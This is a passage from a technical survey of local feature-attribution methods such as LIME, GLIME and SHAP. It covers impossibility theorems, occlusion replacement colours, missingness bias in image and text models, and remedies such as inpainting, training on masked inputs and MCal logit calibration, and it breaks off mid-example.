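Pairs like this are easy to construct by adding a function that is zero on the reachable inputs to any model. The smallest example has one feature, with explained input $x = 1$ and replacement 0, so the two reachable inputs are 1 and 0. Model A outputs $0.6x$ and model B outputs $1.8x - 1.2x^2$.

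| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (replacement) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 1 (explained input) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.20 | −1.20 |

For both models, the surrogate has intercept 0 and coefficient 0.6 and fits its data perfectly. But at the input, $x = 1$, the slope of A is +0.6 and the slope of B, $1.8 - 2.4x$, is −0.6, so a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's.

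The two models differ by $1.2x(1-x)$, which is zero at 0 and at 1, as it would be with any constant $c$ in place of 1.2. The model $0.6x + c\,x(1-x)$ therefore always gets the coefficient 0.6, but its slope at the input is $0.6 - c$, which can be any number.

The statement "replacing the value 1 with 0 lowers the output by 0.6" is true of both models. "Raising the feature a little raises the output" and "larger values give larger outputs" are true only of A. With several parts, even the first statement gets weaker, because the coefficient is then an average of the switch's effect over many combinations of the other parts.

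A second replacement value would distinguish these two models. With 0.5 in place of 0, A gets a coefficient of 0.3 and B gets 0. But adding a multiple of $x(x-0.5)(x-1)$ to either model can still give it any slope at the input without changing the three probed values. No finite set of probes determines the slope unless something else is known about the model.

For text, the question about small changes does not arise, because a word cannot be partly present, but the question about other inputs remains. Deleting words from "not bad film" gives eight texts, and these do not include "awful film" or the word "bad" in a different review.

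### How far away the probes are

For images, the reachable inputs are the corners of a box with one axis per superpixel, where the photograph and its fully painted-over version are opposite corners. LIME never runs the model on inputs between the corners, or on inputs beyond the photograph in the direction away from the painted-over version.

Tan and colleagues measured how far LIME's samples lie from the original image on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The typical distance was about 0.7 times the image's norm (the square root of its summed squared pixel values). Blacking out half the picture would give roughly the same distance, since $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. A patch's mean colour is the single colour closest to it, so mean-colour variants lie nearer to the original than black ones, but even the nearest variants replace a whole patch.

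The proximity weights are supposed to make up for this, but they can only favour samples that LIME has drawn. With 20 superpixels, the chance that a draw has at most one off is about 2 in 100,000. Nearly all the other samples get the tiny weights described in the previous section, so the ridge penalty determines the result.

Tan and colleagues checked this diagnosis by removing the weights and the penalty separately. Without the weights, LIME became more stable at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5. Without the penalty, it improved only slightly, because a regression with nearly zero weights is badly determined with or without a penalty. With 2,048 samples, the surrogate's fit at those bandwidths was close to zero. The cosine distance in the standard code avoids the tiny weights, but the corners of the box are still just as far from the photograph.

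The function being explained also depends on what replaces the switched-off patches. Tan and colleagues explained the same images using black, white, red, blue, yellow and mean-colour replacements. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between the single top-ranked patches stayed below 0.7. More sampling can't remove this disagreement, since each colour defines a different composed function.

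The Gauss, Laplace and Uniform versions of GLIME add random noise from the named distribution to the input instead of sampling corners, so they need no replacement values. They weight every sample equally and fit a linear model to the outputs. In the one-feature example, a fit to many samples of Gaussian noise around $x = 1$ gives the model's average slope there, which is +0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. GLIME can therefore distinguish the two models, which LIME cannot do. On raw pixels, the Gaussian version coincides with an older method, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

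In the stability tests, the Gaussian version's top-20 lists overlapped by 0.87 across random seeds with only 128 samples, and the overlap barely changed between bandwidths of 0.25 and 5. The on/off version of GLIME from the previous section had a higher overlap of 0.95 at a bandwidth of 0.25, where it almost never switches a patch off, but its overlap dropped to 0.49 at a bandwidth of 5.

Tan and colleagues also scored how well each surrogate predicts the model within a given radius of the input. The noise versions scored best at radii somewhat larger than the width of their own noise, and the best-scoring distribution depended on the radius. The score is $1/(1 + \text{mean squared error})$, which penalizes errors in probabilities only lightly. A surrogate that is wrong by 0.2 everywhere still scores 0.96.

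Ten participants then rated explanations from 1 to 5. They gave LIME 2.96 and GLIME 3.37 on correctly classified images, and 2.33 and 3.42 on misclassified ones. For the correct predictions, participants rated how well an explanation matched their own intuition. Such a match is no evidence that the explanation described the network correctly, because a network may well use something that people would not.

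A person might ask what the model would output without a particular patch. When parts are no longer simply on or off, the coefficients don't measure this, because adding slight noise to a photograph of a dog removes nothing from it. Coefficients from noisy samples instead measure how the output changes when the values in the image vary slightly.

The detector from the previous section outputs 1 when every pixel in a shape is brighter than a threshold. If those pixels are well above the threshold, small noise never changes the output, and every coefficient in the noise versions tends to zero as the number of samples grows. On/off LIME with black patches, by contrast, gives positive coefficients to exactly the patches that the shape touches. So the noise versions suit questions about small changes and are nearly useless for questions about removing parts of the input. They also need inputs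 that can vary continuously. Tan and colleagues compared LIME only with the on/off version of GLIME in their test on film reviews.

### Rows of a table that share a code

Each presence vector stands for exactly one rebuilt input in text and images, but for a whole region of inputs in tabular data. These regions are very unequal in size.

Ten numerical columns, each cut at its quartiles into four bins, divide the space of rows into $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ boxes. The presence vector records only whether a row falls in the explained row's bin in each column, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ codes. A code with $k$ ones covers $3^{10-k}$ boxes, because the row's value in each column that is off could be in any of three bins. Only the code of all ones identifies a single box, while the code of all zeros covers $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ boxes.

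In LIME's sampling, each column matches with probability one quarter, so a random row lands in the explained box about once in a million draws, and a sample of 5,000 rows has about a 0.5% chance of containing such a row. About 280 of the 5,000 rows will have the all-zero code, but they are spread over 59,049 boxes, so more than 99% of those boxes contain no sampled row.

Sokol and Flach illustrate this loss of information with a grid whose lines follow a classifier's boundary. The explained instance is in the second box of the top row. The first box belongs to one class and the third and fourth to the other, but all three get the same code, so the surrogate can't represent the boundary that the grid captured.

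The loss can also hide a feature's effect entirely. Suppose a model's risk score depends on one column and averages 0.9 in the lowest quartile, 0.5 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.1 in the highest. The explained row is in the second quartile. The average outside that quartile is $(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5$, the same as inside, so the coefficient is 0. Yet moving to the lowest quartile raises the average score by 0.4, and moving to the highest lowers it by 0.4.

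A more flexible surrogate would not recover this, because even a lookup table with a separate entry for each of the 1,024 codes must give the same prediction for every row that shares a code. In the "not bad film" example, by contrast, adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" would have made the surrogate exact.

Sokol and Flach suggest sampling ordinary rows and recording the code of each, rather than sampling codes and inventing rows to match. This removes the randomness of the back-map but loses the variety and the focus on the explained row that sampling codes provides. Separating the merged boxes still requires changing the bins, for instance by letting a decision tree place their edges where the model's predictions change.

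### The impossibility theorems

The two-curve example might look like a curiosity, since someone built model B to cause trouble. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general for a family of methods that includes SHAP. They study attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the model's output minus the average output on a baseline: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$, with $X$ drawn from the baseline. The baseline may be the training data or a single replacement.
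- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives what it would have received had its own function been the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients.

The theorems concern a user who has the attribution of one feature at one input and wants to know how the model behaves when that feature moves within some distance $\delta$ of its present value. The user chooses between two descriptions, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are taken for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 and 0.5, and someone who always gives the same answer gets 1 and 0. For any complete and linear method,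 and any rule for reading its output, the main theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which is no better than guessing.

This requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and a single training row with a distant value is enough for that. Second, the model class must contain functions that follow the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition at moderate size.

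A one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. Let the input again be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Take a model that falls through this range with slope −0.6, from 0.72 at 0.8 to 0.6 at the input and 0.48 at 1.2. By completeness, the attribution is $f(1) - f(0) = 0.6 - f(0)$, and we have not yet chosen $f(0)$. The attribution is +0.6 if $f(0)$ is 0, 0 if it is 0.6, and −0.5 if it is 1.1. In each case, a straight line from the chosen value at 0 to 0.72 at 0.8 completes the model.

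A falling output is therefore compatible with every possible attribution, and the same construction shows that a rising output is too. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because we can choose a model that depends on only one of them, and the method must treat that feature as if it were the only one.

The theorem matters because people read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which the analysts took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio of overall survival. A zero doesn't justify that conclusion, for the same reason it didn't for "bad" in the film review.

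Typical models might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over very simple models. They took $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope. They put the probability that the signs disagree between 25% and 50%.

With $n = 2$ one can check this by hand. For a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. This depends heavily on the distance of the baseline. If the baseline is the single value 0.9, which also meets the proposition's condition, the signs differ for fewer than 1% of models. The range holds for baselines centred on zero, but not for every baseline that the proposition allows.

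Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On the images, where the features were single pixels, every method was close to guessing. The version of LIME tested drew Gaussian noise around the input, so its better results support GLIME's kind of sampling, not on/off vectors.

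The theorems have limits. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. For small enough changes, a test based on the gradient has perfect specificity and sensitivity, if the gradient exists, while complete and linear methods can fail even there. The theorems concern changes that stop short of the baseline, and a user who has a single explanation and no other knowledge of the model. They do not affect the claim that the attributions add up to the difference between the output on the original and the average output on the baseline, which is true by construction.

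The theorem does not cover on/off LIME, because its coefficients need not sum to any particular value, but the same conclusion holds. The coefficients depend only on the model's values at the corners of the box. As long as the neighbourhood contains no corner except the input itself, the model can take any values at the other corners, and the straight-line construction works as before.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a range $\delta$, draw $n$ random values from that range, run the model on each, and report an effect if any output changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This never reports an effect where the output is constant. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the procedure finds a real effect with probability at least

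$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features may act together. For ten pixels at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

### Approximation over a stated neighbourhood

These failures can also be understood by treating an explanation as an approximation that holds over some region of inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats many popular methods as the same procedure, which fits a simple model to a complicated one over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

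They prove a "no free lunch" theorem about this procedure. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input on which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof takes the input where the explanation is most wrong and uses the line segment from the explained input to it as the second neighbourhood.

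On the range from 0 to 2, the best straight-line approximation to Model B has a maximum error of 0.6. The on/off explanation, $0.6x$, has no error on the neighbourhood {0, 1}, but its error grows to 2.4 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. If a model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous, as it should be.

On this view, the coefficient of 0.6 for model B is a perfect approximation on two points, and the mistake is to read it as describing the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that their result is stronger, because it shows that the failure occurs in the region around the input, which the user cares about, while Han and colleagues show only that it occurs somewhere. Both are right, and their results are compatible. The neighbourhood of an on/off method is not the region around the input, so a user who wants to know about that region has picked the wrong method.

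To support a claim about a model with a surrogate, the user first states which inputs the claim is about, then picks a method that samples those inputs, and then measures the surrogate's error on them. This is difficult with on/off explanations because they sample inputs such as photographs with half the patches greyed out, and it is hard to see who would have a question about those. It is also disputed whether a model's outputs on such pictures mean much. The linear surrogate may fit badly even on these inputs, as the 36% for "not bad film" showed.

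Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with the set of models the person considers possible, keep those that give the observed output on the explained row, and then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this last step makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the set's members can fit random labels on randomly drawn rows (the Rademacher complexity).

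By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values of a row depend only on the average output and on the outputs for rows that share at least one exact value with it. A deep tree can fit any finite set of rows that share no value with it, using boxes small enough to exclude every row that does. The SHAP values therefore rule out no behaviour on fresh data. This holds even for sums of deep one-column trees, where SHAP recovers each column's contribution exactly.

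If the tree's depth is known to be limited, SHAP becomes informative once there are enough rows to test, because a shallow tree has too few leaves to fit arbitrary labels and also match the average output that the SHAP values reveal. Gradients are likewise uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change too fast. It also helps if the developer vouches that the explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region around the input.

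A guarantee of this kind would make the coefficient in the one-feature example informative about the slope at the input. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the slope at the input is within $\beta/2$ of the coefficient. With $\beta = 1$, a coefficient of 0.6 means a slope between 0.1 and 1.1, so raising the feature slightly raises the output. For model B, $\beta$ is 2.4, so the slope could be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.8. If the replacement is at distance $D$ from the input instead of 1, the coefficient divided by $D$ is within $\beta D/2$ of the slope. Distant replacements, like those Tan and colleagues measured, therefore need much stronger smoothness guarantees.

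Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. They doubt that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for a right to an explanation. Recipients who see only the explanations have another reason for caution, since a model can be designed to behave differently on the probes than on real inputs.

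On/off explanations can be informative, so calling them "meaningless" goes too far. A reader who knows that the output at 1 is 0.6 and the coefficient is 0.6 can work out that the output at 0 is exactly 0. If the feature is a hospital's marker on an X-ray and the replacement is a clean film, that may be what the reader wanted to know. Rademacher complexity concerns randomly drawn rows, and any single synthetic row has probability zero. If the set of possible models is rich enough, the output on that row puts no limit on the outputs elsewhere, so learning it does not count as information by this measure.

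## Occlusion and deletion experiments: does switching a part off remove it?

The X-ray example assumed an ideal replacement, a clean film in place of one with a hospital's marker on it. Most replacements are cruder, like the flat colour that LIME paints over an image region. Experiments have found that such a patch can mislead either because the model still recognises the covered content or because the patch itself pushes the model towards some answer, as a new object in the picture might.

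### How much a colour hides

Sokol and Flach compared colours for covering parts of ImageNet photographs, using Inception v3, a convolutional network. They scaled each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and divided it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions. They covered every possible number of regions, from none to all, with 100 random patterns for each number. They tested eleven colouring strategies: six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), each region's own mean colour, and four random schemes, in which the covered regions either share a random colour or get one each. They measured the squared difference between the probability of the photograph's top class before and after covering. A small difference means that the network still recognised the picture.

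Of the eleven strategies, mean colour changed the probability least, and its gap to the rest widened as the regions got smaller. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a small region is nearly uniform and looks much the same when filled with its mean colour. Filling all 71 regions of a finely cut photograph this way produces a mosaic of the same scene, even though every region counts as removed. The other ten strategies had similar effects, though giving each region its own random colour left the pictures very slightly easier to recognise, because the outlines between regions remain.

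The choice of fill colour can greatly change the prediction for a single photograph. A classifier labelled one picture "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. Sokol and Flach cut it into 11 regions and covered all but one. The probability was still 78% with mean colour and 56% with a different random colour for each region, but only 15% with black. Any explanation of this photograph depends on this choice. If the one visible region always stays on, the Shapley values of the other ten must add up to 6 percentage points with mean colour, 28 with random colours and 69 with black.

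Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid mean colour, LIME's default, and the evidence supports them. The evidence in favour of black is much weaker. A large change in probability can mean that the patch hid the content or that the patch itself disrupted the network's prediction, and the squared difference can't separate the two. The other ten colourings have average curves that coincide, but they aren't interchangeable, because Tan and colleagues found that changing the colour often changes which patch ranks first for a single photograph. Sokol and Flach leave the choice of a neutral colour open, since blue, for instance, suggests sky or water.

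### The snow example

These results led Sokol and Flach to question LIME's best-known demonstration, in which snow in the background biased a classifier that had to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs. The mean colour of a snowy region is off-white. Switching the region off therefore replaces snow with something that looks like snow, the probability hardly moves, and the region gets a small coefficient whether or not the classifier relies on it. (The formula for linear models gave the extreme case, a coefficient of exactly 0 when the model weights all pixels of a patch equally.)

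This criticism is fair but limited. Sokol and Flach reason from their colour experiments and do not report rerunning the wolf classifier. The error they describe would also hide a reliance on snow, so it can't account for an explanation that highlights the snow. The 2016 LIME paper used grey patches, which do change a white background. The criticism applies in full to someone who runs the default software on a snowy picture today, finds small coefficients on the background and concludes that the classifier ignores it.

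### Missingness bias and its measure

Grey and black patches hide more, but they bring the other problem. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 grey-patched variants of each. The photographs showed dogs, nails and much else, but a standard network assigned about 20.5% of the 100,000 variants to three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). A picture with grey patches scattered over it looks rather like a jigsaw puzzle, so the network's answer is a reasonable response to the patches and has little to do with what they cover.

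Jain, Salman and colleagues named this effect **missingness bias**, a systematic shift in a model's outputs that comes from the replacement itself. The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class with and without replacements. If $q_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ is the share after switching parts off at random, then

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'_c \log \frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

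The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the label shares on masked inputs from those on intact inputs. It is 0 when the two sets of shares agree and grows as they move apart. For example, if a classifier labels half of the intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 80% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.19$.

The measure misses some errors and counts some correct behaviour as error. A model that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on every masked scan would get every one wrong and still score 0, because the overall shares would not change. Conversely, when a patch covers the whole tumour, "healthy" is a sensible answer, yet it raises the score. The score therefore mixes two effects that need to be separated, that of the replacement and that of losing information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature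 Attribution Explanations*, partly answer this second worry. Their brain-scan classifier drifted towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the problem with occlusion comes from the altered images or from the networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so a removed region must be filled in. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so the tokens for a removed region can be left out.

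"Missingness Bias in Model Debugging" compares a convolutional ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It removes patches of 16 by 16 pixels by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. With half of each image removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread over all the classes. The ResNet's prediction changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's new predictions remained related to the original ones.

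Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists did. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

In a second test, they ranked the patches four ways for each network: by LIME's explanation of that network, of a copy trained from a different random seed, and of the other kind of network, and at random. They then removed the top patches in each ranking from the image and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate, because blacking out almost any patch was enough. On the transformer, the ranking from its own explanation changed predictions fastest,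 the copy's came second, and the ResNet's and the random one had little effect.

This was strong evidence in 2022 that the convolutional network's explanations were largely an artefact. Later measurements suggest that using a transformer doesn't always solve the problem. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, Sridhar and colleagues found a bias of 0.170 for a transformer with black patches and 0.150 when they modified it to ignore the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues had done. On brain scans, the same modification raised the bias slightly, from 0.118 to 0.140. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the type of network. They also tested boosted decision trees, which can accept missing table entries directly. On a breast cancer dataset, leaving the entries missing gave a bias of 0.213, about twice the 0.102 from filling in averages, so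 a model's ability to accept missing inputs doesn't guarantee a lower bias.

### Can one really delete a word?

Text appears to escape the problem, since deleting a word really does take it out of the input, as Sokol and Flach point out.

Deleting a word may leave text that nobody would write, unlike the text the model learned from. For example, removing "bad" from "not bad film" leaves "not film". Deletion also joins words that were apart and shifts every later word to a new position, which affects language models because they encode position.

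Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured the cost. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, to judge film-review sentiment (SST-2) and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

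- deleting the tokens, so that the text gets shorter;
- putting a special mask token in their place;
- setting the attention mask so that the model ignores them;
- replacing their embeddings with zeros;
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible words that another language model supplied.

Every method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each method's texts were. The attention mask and the mask token did best. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. With BERT, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

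Hase and colleagues and Sokol and Flach interpret small changes in a model's output in opposite ways. When covering regions of an image barely changes the probability, Sokol and Flach say that the replacement failed to remove the content. When removing words barely changes accuracy, Hase and colleagues say that the replacement kept the input familiar. Mean colour is therefore the worst replacement for images by Sokol and Flach's standard, but it might well be the best by Hase and colleagues' standard. Neither test settles how well a part was removed, because a small change can come from leaked information and a large one from an unfamiliar input. Mask tokens, for example, leak how many words are missing and where, which deletion does not.

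More recent evidence on deletion is mixed too. Sridhar and colleagues compared deleting words with replacing them with a placeholder string when Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions. Missingness bias was slightly lower with deletion on one set of questions (0.150 versus 0.161) and higher on the other (0.259 versus 0.189).

### Filling the gap with generated content

If a grey patch is the problem, one could put something plausible there instead. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) combines LIME with an inpainter, a neural network that fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. The resulting method, LIME-G, leaves the rest of LIME unchanged, including the 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples.

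In one example, a network recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible. An explanation built on such samples would attribute nearly all of the prediction to the background.

LIME-G did better than LIME on most of Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, by modest margins. They drew a box around the highlighted area of each heatmap and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. LIME missed in 28.05% of images and LIME-G in 26.55%. They also blanked out pixels from the most to the least important and measured the average remaining probability, where lower is better. On ImageNet, LIME scored 0.136, LIME-G 0.117 and a random heatmap 0.208. LIME and LIME-G scored about the same on a third test, which measures how well the network classifies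 the highlighted patch on its own. LIME-G's heatmaps also varied less between random seeds. The network often gave grey variants a probability near zero whichever superpixels were missing, so LIME had little signal to fit. With inpainted variants, the probability fell mainly when something important was removed.

Both accuracy tests have flaws. The first scores a heatmap on how well it finds the object, but the network may rely on something else. The second scores it by blanking out pixels, which creates the unfamiliar images that LIME-G was meant to avoid.

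The inpainter works well when it fills a hole in a background, but when it was given only a bird and had to generate the surroundings, it added feathers and beaks to them. LIME's samples often remove half the picture, so they can require either kind of filling. Across 1,000 pictures, LIME was more stable than LIME-G on birds and medium-sized objects, while LIME-G was more stable on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. A good inpainter creates a subtler problem. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, so the input contained a plausible copy of a part that was marked as off.

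### Training on masked inputs

Another approach keeps the crude replacement and trains the model on it. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half of the patches missing from the training images. The ResNet then kept its predictions through the removal of many more patches, and its own LIME explanation did better than the other three lists in the removal test. Retraining made little difference to the transformer.

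Hase and colleagues did the same for text and called it Counterfactual Training. Each training batch contains every example twice, once intact and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, both with the same label. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also made almost no difference whether words were removed with a mask token, an attention mask or deletion.

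Counterfactual Training also changed how explanations scored. One score, *sufficiency*, is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. On SNLI, picking word subsets at random and keeping the best one gave the standard model a score of −1.5 points, meaning it was on average more confident in a fragment than in the whole text. After Counterfactual Training, the same search scored 15.4. On BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the standard model's confidence by 52 points and the retrained model's by 36. Hase and colleagues conclude that standard models only look easier to explain, because odd inputs push their confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the gap may also be real, since a model trained on fragments may learn to depend less on any one word.

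### Correcting the outputs: MCal

Retraining is expensive, and impossible for someone who can only query a model through a company's interface. Sridhar and colleagues proposed a much cheaper repair, MCal, which leaves the model as it is and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities. If $\ell$ is the list of logits for $m$ classes, MCal replaces it with

$$R(\ell) = W\ell + b,$$

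where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ a list of $m$ constants. To choose $W$ and $b$, one runs the model on pairs of intact and masked inputs and minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction on the masked input and the class that the model gave the intact one. This objective is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fitting can get stuck. Four classes need 20 numbers, and fitting took seconds in their tests. With 1,000 classes the count passes a million, and overfitting becomes a risk.

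Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each share of missing parts, which matters for explanations. Suppose blacking out any patch of a scan lowers the model's tumour logit minus its healthy logit by 0.1, whatever the patch contains. A linear surrogate fitted to this difference gives every patch, even an empty corner, an extra 0.1 in favour of "tumour". A correction that depends on how many patches are missing can add back 0.1 for each. A single correction adds the same constant however many are missing, so it changes the surrogate's intercept but leaves the error in the coefficients.

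They measured these biases on images and text, averaged over the shares of missing parts. The first column of figures uses black patches or the placeholder string, and the second uses the dataset's mean colour or deletion.

| Data | Unchanged model | Other replacement | Retrained | Architecture ignores gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
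| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |

With two equally common classes, a bias of 0.17 means the model predicts one class about 78% of the time, and a bias of 0.0088 means about 57%. MCal had the lowest bias on four of these five datasets and on all three tabular ones. Part of its lead over retraining comes from using a separate correction for each share of missing parts, while the retrained model had to handle all shares at once. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with a single correction typically does worse than retraining.

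Sridhar and colleagues describe missingness bias as "superficial" because a small correction, MCal, removes most of it. This seems right for class frequencies, which are what their measure tracks, but a correction fitted to recover the original classes will naturally do well on that measure. The evidence that explanations improve is weaker. LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model got better sufficiency scores after MCal. In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance in a question about a drug's side effects, which is medically sensible. This doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini's answer depended on the word, and Sridhar and colleagues ask for expert review and further tests.

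### Which model does the repaired explanation describe?

Retraining and MCal both produce a model that answers differently on masked inputs, and an explanation is based entirely on those answers. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. Hase and colleagues state the objection before offering their own remedy. When a trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces words in its input, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall. The model might have answered differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but then it would be a different model.

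Hase and colleagues reply that an explanation can be true and still mislead. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and explains it by swapping the word for the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in training on this task. That output reflects the random starting weights and the settings of the training run. People who hear a word was "important" expect to learn what the model picked up from its data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

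The objection no longer holds if the altered model is the one in use. A company that deploys a network trained on masked inputs, and explains that network, describes the right model and loses a little accuracy. If it deploys the original and explains a retrained copy, the explanation is about the copy and may not fit the original. In Jain and colleagues' own test on the transformer, an explanation from an otherwise identical network with a different seed did worse than the network's own explanation.

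MCal falls between these cases. Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected classifier to be the one in use, but users submit intact inputs, on which the correction has little effect. The original and corrected classifiers can therefore agree on nearly every input users submit and still differ on the masked variants that produce the explanation. Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing parts adds to the problem, because the corrected output then depends on how many parts the explainer switched off as well as on the rebuilt input. An auditor who receives only the corrected explanation can't tell how much of it comes from the original model. Publishing the explanation with and without the correction would at least show that.

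### Should the rebuilt input be realistic?

Behind the choice of remedy lies a disagreement about what "switched off" should mean. It is easiest to see in a table, where one can write both answers down. Let $S$ be the set of features that are on. The *interventional* approach keeps their values and fills the others from the data without regard to them:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

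The *observational* approach averages only over cases in which the features in $S$ really have those values:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

A switched-off feature can be filled in with values drawn from its marginal distribution, or from its distribution conditional on the features left on. The two methods agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, marginal sampling can create combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and conditional sampling avoids them.

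Take an invented lending model with two yes/no features, "owns a home" and "lives in district A". In the data they always coincide, and half of the applicants have both. The model outputs 1 for home owners and 0 for everyone else, and never uses the district. For an applicant with both features:

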